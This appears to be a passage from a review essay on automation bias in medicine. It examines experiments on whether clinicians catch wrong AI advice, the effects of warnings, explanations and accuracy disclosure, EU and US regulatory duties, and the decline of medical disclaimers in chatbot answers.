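*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found a similar split among clinicians. As groups, junior and experienced clinicians seem to trust AI about as much as they should, since juniors trust it more and have more to gain from its help. But individual clinicians often could not reliably tell which recommendations to trust.

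### People who knew the rate

After the tissue-classification task, Vicente and Matute asked participants how often the AI had been wrong. In their first experiment, the students who had received no accuracy figure came closest to the true error rate of 16.7% but followed the most wrong advice.

The second experiment had a similar pattern. Afterwards, 93% of the people who had read a general warning said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the unwarned group. Only people who said they had noticed errors were asked to estimate the error rate, and their average estimates were 24.4% in the warned group and 20.5% in the unwarned group. Counting everyone else's estimate as zero would lower these averages to about 23% and 17%. The unwarned group's average would then be almost exactly right, even though that group followed far more of the wrong advice than the warned group did.

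In the third experiment, about 85% of the warned group and 81% of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors, and their estimates averaged 20% and 19.3%. The warned group followed 32% of the wrong advice and the unwarned group followed 35%. These averages could combine people who noticed errors and rejected them with people who noticed nothing and followed everything, so they don't establish that people noticed the errors and followed them anyway.

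By a rough calculation, failing to notice the AI's errors explains only part of the problem. Even if everyone who noticed no errors followed all ten wrong recommendations, the people who did notice errors must have followed at least about 20% of the wrong advice, in both groups. People working without AI got only 4% of the same samples wrong, so even those who knew the AI made mistakes were misled far more often than they would have erred alone.

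Because people gave their estimates at the end, some may have worked out the error rate only when asked. If they had gradually discovered the errors during the task, they should have followed fewer of them as it went on, but in the third experiment they followed more.

In the same experiment, people who followed more of the wrong advice also tended to consider the AI more accurate (r = 0.374, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This could mean that people who trusted the AI more checked its advice less. It could equally mean that people who missed an error counted that recommendation as correct and so estimated a lower error rate. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking participants to estimate the error rate every ten samples and seeing whether their estimates change before or after their behaviour does.

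### Physicians who saw the outcomes

In the tissue task, a single sample was enough to reveal an error, but sometimes the evidence against an AI appears only across many patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice such evidence. They used Prolific to recruit people who said they worked as doctors. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they had 105 participants in one experiment and 118 in another.

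The doctors imagined treating an invented disease with a drug still under development. An AI had labelled 30 of their 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. Both groups recovered at the same rate, so the labels did not predict recovery. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for both groups, and in the second it had no effect.

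| | Experiment 1, effective drug | Experiment 2, useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
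| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. In both experiments, their ratings were about 20 points higher for the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. The doctors in the second experiment also believed that a useless drug worked.

In the first experiment, the doctors' own decisions helped to hide the AI's mistake. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, a doctor would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the others, which fit the labels. To discover that the labels were wrong, she had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only.

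Even that comparison was weak evidence. She would have treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, roughly three doctors in ten would see recovery rates differ by 15 points or more through luck alone. A doctor who began by trusting the labels could therefore reasonably have kept some of that trust after 60 patients, although Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI.

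The doctors' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The average doctor saw about 24 of 35 treated patients recover and 18 of 25 untreated ones. With so few patients, chance might make a useless drug look slightly helpful, but it would not justify rating the drug's effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients. People commonly credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway, and the labels seem to have strengthened that illusion for the patients who got the drug most often.

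The researchers asked the doctors how reliable the AI was only once, at the end of the first experiment. The average answer was 3.65 out of 5, between neutral and somewhat reliable. Because they asked only once, the researchers couldn't tell whether the outcomes had lowered the doctors' trust. They found no relation between the answers and how the doctors used the drug, so doctors who thought the AI unreliable did not clearly treat the two kinds of patient more alike.

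Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, had no medical history to consult and did not know whether the AI had been validated. Doctors are also trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The effect is not specific to AI either. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using a classification they did not attribute to AI.

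These experiments didn't test whether a warning would have helped, because no doctor received one. A doctor warned that the labels might be wrong would have known what to test, but to test it she would have had to treat both kinds of patient alike and keep count.

### Clues on the screen

A more favourable test gives clinicians a sign that a particular output is wrong. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news release by Malcom and Smith, describes such an experiment, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Each clinician saw nine vignettes, according to The Hospitalist.

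Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers had also trained some models to be biased. One rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray, highlighting the areas that had most influenced the model. When the model was biased, the heat map highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in old age. This resembles the irrelevant highlight in the worked example, and a clinician who understood it would have had good reason to discard the model's rating. But the heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

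Jabbour reasons that clinicians have to understand both the AI's explanation and what it implies about the model. A doctor can know how pneumonia looks on an X-ray without knowing what a coloured patch over a bone means. She might take it for a slightly misplaced mark on the lung, or ignore it because she is looking for disease.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice. The participants were 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays, first without advice and then with a suggested diagnosis from a simulated AI, which was right in 75% of cases. Some suggestions came with a box around the relevant part of the image, and others with similar X-rays from earlier patients.

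| Explanation | Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on this patient's X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar X-rays from other patients | 85.3% | 26.1% |

RSNA's press release on the experiment, *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), gives these figures. The boxes helped when the advice was right, but the kind of explanation made no detectable difference when the advice was wrong. The published figures don't include the physicians' accuracy before they saw the advice, so they might have made some of the mistakes in the last column without it.

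The physicians' timing suggests that most of them did not sense a problem. Prinster and colleagues found no sign that physicians spent longer on wrong advice, as would be expected if it had struck them as odd. Physicians also agreed with wrong advice faster when it came with a box. The researchers conclude that explanations affected physicians even when they were unaware of it.

Physicians showed one sign of telling right advice from wrong. Those with more expertise in the task rated right advice as much more useful than wrong advice, and the difference was smaller among those with less expertise. Physicians gave these ratings after settling on a diagnosis, so an expert could have found the advice unhelpful without knowing the right answer.

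Explanations can do better than this. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists decided whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on images with and without disease) was 83.8% for those who saw explanations and 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's output. Both groups detected disease in 90.4% of the images that showed it. The benefit therefore seems to have come entirely from healthy images, where these figures imply accuracy of about 77% with explanations and 68% without.

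That makes sense if an explanation helps mostly by showing people where to look. A radiologist can inspect an area the AI has wrongly highlighted as a lesion and see that it is clear, but no highlight directs her to a lesion the AI has overlooked.

The quality of the explanation also matters. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations and found that they helped people when the AI and its explanation were both right or both flawed. A sound explanation attached to a wrong answer misled people into agreeing with the answer. For an LLM, this could be an accurate account of a patient's symptoms followed by the wrong disease. A doctor who checks the account and finds no errors may then trust the diagnosis too.

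Some explanations expose only certain errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used an AI that determined a cancer's stage, or how far it had spread. One kind of explanation let them verify individual lesions, but not how the AI had used those lesions to determine the stage. They most trusted explanations that followed familiar clinical reasoning. Such explanations are easier to check, but their familiarity may also make them persuasive when the AI is wrong.

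The format of an LLM's answer seems to matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises research by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists did best when the model explained its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although doctors use such lists every day. A doctor can compare each step of the reasoning with the image, but a list may give her little to check beyond the names of diseases.

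### What spotting an error requires

To spot a wrong output, a clinician needs evidence that doesn't depend on that output, the skill to read the evidence, time to check it, and a reason to check that particular case.

The evidence needed to spot an error may be missing. For example, an LLM might diagnose a common infection in a patient who has a rare immune disease, when only a blood test that nobody has ordered could distinguish the two. A doctor who doubted the diagnosis could not find the mistake in the notes, but might order the test. The LLM's explanation is also weak evidence, because whatever caused the wrong answer may have shaped the explanation too.

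When a clinician can examine the evidence herself, her own reading is usually her best clue to whether the AI is wrong. The more accurate she is, the more likely it is that the AI is wrong when they disagree. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of yes/no cases, and her mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes. If she is right 70% of the time alone, the AI is wrong in 37% of their disagreements, so she should usually accept its answer. If she is right 90% of the time, that figure rises to 69%, and she should usually keep her own.

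A small preprint, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the difference. Twenty-one clinicians judged from medical notes whether a child had autism. In half the cases, software underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis, but the clinicians did not know when it was wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 66.67% of the time. These percentages imply only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians, so they are very weak evidence. Clinicians were highly confident whether the software was right or wrong, so they could not have used their confidence to decide which cases to recheck.

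Even skilled clinicians will often be wrong when they reject advice from an accurate system. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, otology professors and residents diagnosed images of the ear, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. They disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were right 95.9% of the time in the 395 cases where they accepted its answer, but only 31.7% of the time in the 104 where they rejected it.

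That last figure comes mostly from the AI having been right in most disagreements, rather than from clinicians doubting it at the wrong times. The exact acceptance rates depend on how many of the unsuccessful rejections involved right advice, but the clinicians accepted at least 84% of the AI's right answers in these cases and at most a third of its wrong ones. This gives a d′ of at least 1.4, far higher than the 0.4 in Berger and colleagues' pooled data. Clinicians can therefore tell good advice from bad in some tasks, including this one, where they had an image to examine and had already committed to a diagnosis of their own.

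Even a skilled clinician has limited time to check AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), cites earlier research in which people deferred more to an AI as its output became harder to verify. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient can look again at an X-ray but can't repeat the reasoning behind a page of text.

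People may also fail to check the AI's advice even when they have the evidence, skill and time to do so. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the cells were on the screen, people working alone misjudged only 4% of the critical samples, and the task had no apparent time limit. Those with AI still followed about a third of the wrong advice. They seem to have lacked a reason to examine those samples more closely than the rest, because the AI's label looked the same whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

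A remedy that only makes people look harder can't help them catch errors they lack the skill to see. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the median NHS reader, when reading alone, caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. Readers who used the AI with perfect diligence would probably return to about that level, but catching the other 29% would take a more skilled reader or another test. In the tissue task, the same diligence would catch about 96% of the errors. This is one reason to expect a warning to help more in the laboratory than in a screening programme.

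The proposed remedies supply different parts of what a clinician needs.

| Remedy | Skill to read the evidence | Reason to look at this case |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | None | Applies equally to every case |
| Disclosed accuracy | None | Applies equally to every case, or to every flagged or unflagged case if the rates are separate |
| Case-level reliability rating | None | Yes, if the rating is lower for wrong outputs |
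| AI-literacy training | Some skill in judging AI output, little in medicine | Only if it teaches recognisable situations in which the AI fails |
| Failure-exposure training | Some, if trainees practise interpreting the evidence | Yes, for cases that resemble the failures in training |

The table has no column for independent evidence or time because none of the remedies reliably provides either. A reliability rating can save time by letting a doctor concentrate on doubtful cases. It might also be partly independent evidence if it comes from other models, but only to the extent that those models don't share the error. Otherwise the hospital has to supply the evidence and the time, through a second reader, an earlier scan, a further test or a longer appointment.

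The traffic light in the second Lahore trial and the lessons on missed faults in the spacecraft simulation both directed people to a particular part of the work. The light picked out individual recommendations, and the lessons made students watch the readings while the aid was silent. People also had to be able to do something useful once they looked. The Lahore doctors could fall back on conventional medical knowledge, and the students had learned to find faults by hand.

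### Whether general doubt leads to checking

One objection is that a warning can help even if it doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. If it makes a clinician examine every case more carefully, she may find evidence she would otherwise have missed, which would improve her judgment of individual cases.

Vicente and Matute's second experiment offers some support. The warned group was significantly more likely to report having noticed errors, and it followed less of the wrong advice. However, people who have read that an AI makes mistakes may also be more willing to say they saw some. In the third experiment, the warning made little difference to how many people reported errors or how much wrong advice they followed while the AI was on.

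Kunar and Watson's strong warning about computer-aided detection (CAD) provides better support, because it raised d′, a measure of how well people told cancer from healthy tissue, when CAD's red box was wrong. If the warning had only made people more or less willing to report cancer, d′ should have stayed the same, so it must have changed what they based their decisions on.

They could have done this without knowing which boxes were wrong. Their response times didn't suggest more thorough checking, so they probably just gave every box less weight. That improves decisions when the box is wrong, and it did little harm when the box was right because the pasted cancers were easy to recognise.

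The objection therefore holds for tasks that people can do well without the AI, because doubting all of its advice equally leads them to rely less on it and more on better evidence. The objection is weaker for a radiologist who needs the software because she overlooks some cancers. If she gave less weight to every mark, she would miss some of the cancers that the marks reveal. Doubt helps her only if it makes her really look again and she then sees something new.

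Such checking takes more time per error caught when errors are rare. If a radiologist spends one extra minute on each of 1,000 outputs, she spends nearly 17 hours in total. If 5% of the outputs are wrong and she recognises half of those, she catches 25 errors, or one for every 40 minutes of checking. If 20% were wrong, she would catch one every ten minutes. A hospital that expects a warning to work by prompting extra checks has to put those hours on the rota, or the radiologist will have to take them from other patients.

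## What regulators and manufacturers rely on

European law requires some of these remedies. Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, organisations must teach their staff about AI. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must also state how accurate those systems are and help users stay aware of automation bias. The legal category "high-risk" includes AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, such as software that marks mammograms, and some other systems, such as those that triage emergency patients.

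The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the high-risk duties the most consequential change.

| Article | Duty | Applies from | Evidence that would show it protects patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support AI literacy among staff | February 2025, reworded in July 2026 | Trained clinicians follow less wrong advice than untrained ones, without rejecting much more right advice |
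| 13 and 15 | State a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for medical devices | Clinicians who get the figures make better decisions than clinicians who don't |
| 14 | Enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to stay aware of automation bias | The same dates | Overseers catch more of the system's own errors than they would without the manufacturer's measures |

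The original Article 4 required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to *EU AI Act* (2026) by KI-Campus, a German platform for AI courses. KI-Campus welcomed the outcome.

A hospital can therefore comply by running a course, whether or not the course changes what its doctors do. This requirement is realistic because little is known about which courses work, but it gives hospitals little reason to check whether their own course works. Article 4 also covers AI outside the high-risk category, so it would usually be the only one of these duties that applies when a hospital gives its doctors a general chatbot.

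As adopted in 2024, Articles 13 and 15 don't prescribe a particular measure of accuracy. A manufacturer could state a single overall percentage, from which a radiologist could infer very little about a flagged or an unflagged mammogram. She may never see the figure, because the instructions go to the hospital.

Article 13 also requires manufacturers to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. This is closer to what the radiologist Nina Kottler asks for, but it will help only if manufacturers are specific. A radiologist can't act on a statement like "Performance may vary with image quality."

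Article 14 relies most directly on the idea that being aware of automation bias protects people from it. The evidence for this is mixed. Lessons on automation bias reduced one kind of error among students in a simulated cockpit but had no detectable effect on professional aircrews. The article sets no target for how many errors overseers should catch, so a manufacturer might try to comply by putting a paragraph about automation bias in the manual.

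### When the clinician's check replaces the regulator's

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless the software meets four conditions, which Congress set in 2016. Software that analyses medical images fails the first condition, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, so a program that marks mammograms is a device. The fourth requires that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug could therefore be exempt from FDA review if it shows the reasons for its suggestion and meets the other conditions.

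This fourth condition substitutes the clinician's check for the regulator's. It protects patients only if clinicians who can see the reasons use them to reject wrong recommendations. Physicians who saw CORA's sources often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one, and heat maps did not protect hospital clinicians from biased models. To justify the condition, researchers would need to show clinicians the same recommendations with and without the reasons, and report how often the clinicians accepted right and wrong ones.

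Lawyers give different accounts of how FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), treats automation bias. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions, both of which used to affect whether software counted as merely supporting a clinician. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that FDA still highlights automation bias, especially when time is short, and still regulates software for time-critical decisions as a device.

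Both accounts could be right if FDA dropped these factors from one condition but kept the concern under the condition about independent review. That would be sensible, because a doctor with two minutes to act can't review the basis for a recommendation, however clearly the software displays it.

Software that does count as a device comes with labelling, which includes its instructions for use. In draft guidance from January 2025, FDA recommended that the labelling of AI-enabled devices describe the model's performance and known limitations. It suggested using a model card, a short standard summary of how a model works and how well it performs. This recommendation resembles the European duty to state accuracy, and it would take the same kind of experiment to show that following it improves clinicians' decisions.

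### The label that US regulators removed

Other US rules have covered predictive tools in electronic health records, such as alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Since January 2025, certified record software with such a tool has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These include who built and funded the tool, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

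The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, less than two years after it began. In October, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published the rule that removes it. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the same rule ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools.

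ONC had explained its reasons in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025). It had no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute, or that the requirement had led hospitals to remove deficient algorithms or test algorithms on their own patients. Developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC also wanted to reduce the burden on developers and to comply with a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI.

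The lack of evidence of use is a weaker argument than it seems, because ONC published the proposal less than a year after the requirement took effect and cited no hospital survey or check of access logs that might have detected use. It also relied on the account of developers who bore the cost of complying. Still, it is easy to believe that few clinicians opened the attributes while treating patients, since a description of how the developer validated a tool doesn't show whether a particular alert is right.

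ONC originally estimated that the attributes could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose and use more accurate models. That argument didn't depend on clinicians reading the attributes at the bedside. Testing it would mean finding out whether hospitals bought better models or retired poor ones. ONC based its conclusion that the benefits were not being realised on a lack of supporting research, and cited no study that had looked for the benefits and failed to find them.

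Some of the intended users wanted to keep the information. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to retain the requirement. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. These letters show that hospitals' representatives valued the information, but not that it led hospitals to make better choices.

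### How often chatbots add a disclaimer

Makers of general chatbots can put a warning in the answer itself, but the models now rarely include one. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 LLMs 500 medical questions each, based on what patients search for online, and repeated every question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

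| Year of the model | LLMs tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The researchers collected all the answers in early 2025, so the table compares older models with newer ones and doesn't show what users saw each year. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety, where a wrong answer can easily do harm.

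The averages fell steadily, but companies also differed widely. Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If the nine models from 2024 count equally, it accounts for about 85% of that year's average, and the other eight average little more than 1%. Disclaimers had therefore almost disappeared from most models a year before the overall average fell below 1%.

The results for medical images are less clear. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But they also report rates of 26% to 69% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, depending on the type of image, which would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10% even if the other three gave no disclaimers. The true decline for images was probably closer to half than to the roughly 95% that the published averages imply.

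The count leaves out advice to consult a doctor, which a model can give without mentioning its own limits. It also leaves out notices that a chatbot's website or app displays around the answer, because the researchers used the models through a programming interface. All the models are now at least a generation old, and a comparable count for 2026 models is hard to find.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is, but they did not test whether disclaimers change what people do. In their image tests, models already added more disclaimers to high-risk images, such as mammograms with probable cancer. Those disclaimers indicate how serious a finding may be, not whether the model is correct. A radiologist who checked only the images with disclaimers would miss the cancers that the model had called normal.

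Nobody has shown that the old disclaimers protected patients, so their decline doesn't prove that patients are less safe. It does give hospitals a reason not to depend on warnings the model generates, since a new version may leave them out. A hospital that wants its doctors to see a warning can put it in the display around the answer.

### Informing users and shifting responsibility

A warning can inform a clinician or shift responsibility to her. "This software misses more cancers in dense breasts" gives a radiologist a reason to search images of dense breasts again. The warning "This software does not replace clinical judgment" doesn't help her with any particular image, but it helps the manufacturer argue that a missed cancer was her mistake.

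A manufacturer that claims its warning informs clinicians should be able to show that they make better decisions with it. If the warning is meant to settle who is responsible, the relevant evidence is how courts, insurers and employers treat it. The experiment with mock jurors showed that accuracy figures can also influence blame.

The figure helped the radiologist in that experiment, but a different one could count against her. If a manufacturer has disclosed that its software misses one cancer in ten, a patient's lawyer might ask why she relied on it. A clear warning could therefore expose her to more blame without making her better at spotting errors.

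Holding the clinician responsible can be reasonable, because she can examine the patient and order another test, and the manufacturer can't. But this makes patients safer only if she can catch the error, and a hospital that bought the software to save time may not give her enough time to check.

The end of the US source attributes similarly moves responsibility from developers to hospitals. Commenters on the proposed rule warned that healthcare providers would have to verify the software's capabilities themselves and negotiate to keep them, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

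### Reasons to disclose accuracy anyway

Accuracy figures can be useful, most clearly in purchasing, even if they never change a clinician's decision. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an early AI system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In its public announcement, the FDA reported that the software had correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

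Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have the eye disease, and compares IDx-DR with a hypothetical rival that has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | IDx-DR | Invented rival |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it finds | 87 | 80 |
| Patients with the disease whom it misses | 13 | 20 |
| Healthy patients whom it refers to a specialist | 95 | 45 |

A clinic with plenty of specialist appointments might choose IDx-DR because it finds seven more patients. A clinic with a long waiting list might prefer the rival product, which would send about 50 fewer healthy people to the specialist. Clinics can make this choice without a doctor having to judge whether a particular result is wrong, but they need figures for both products, measured on similar patients, and somebody with the time to compare them.

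A hospital can also use published accuracy figures to monitor the software. Suppose it checks 100 patients known to have the disease and finds that IDx-DR identified only 74. If the software still had a sensitivity of 87.4%, a result that low would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 such checks. The hospital would know that something was different, perhaps its cameras, its patients or the software version. It could also compare the software's current results with its earlier ones, but only after using it for some time, and that would not reveal a problem present from the start.

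The third use of a published accuracy figure is to hold the manufacturer accountable. Others can check the figure, and a hospital whose own results are much worse can ask for an explanation or a refund. For predictive tools in US health records, hospitals will increasingly need to write this disclosure into their contracts. A large hospital group may be able to insist on it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and probably fewer staff to test the tool.

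The idea that hospitals use accuracy figures in these ways is still largely an assumption. The end of the US requirement lets researchers test it. They could compare which predictive tools hospitals buy, test and retire before and after December 2026, and check whether hospitals whose contracts still require the figures make better choices than other hospitals. Hospitals that insist on the figures may be more careful in other ways too, so researchers would also need to know how the same hospitals chose their tools before the rule changed.
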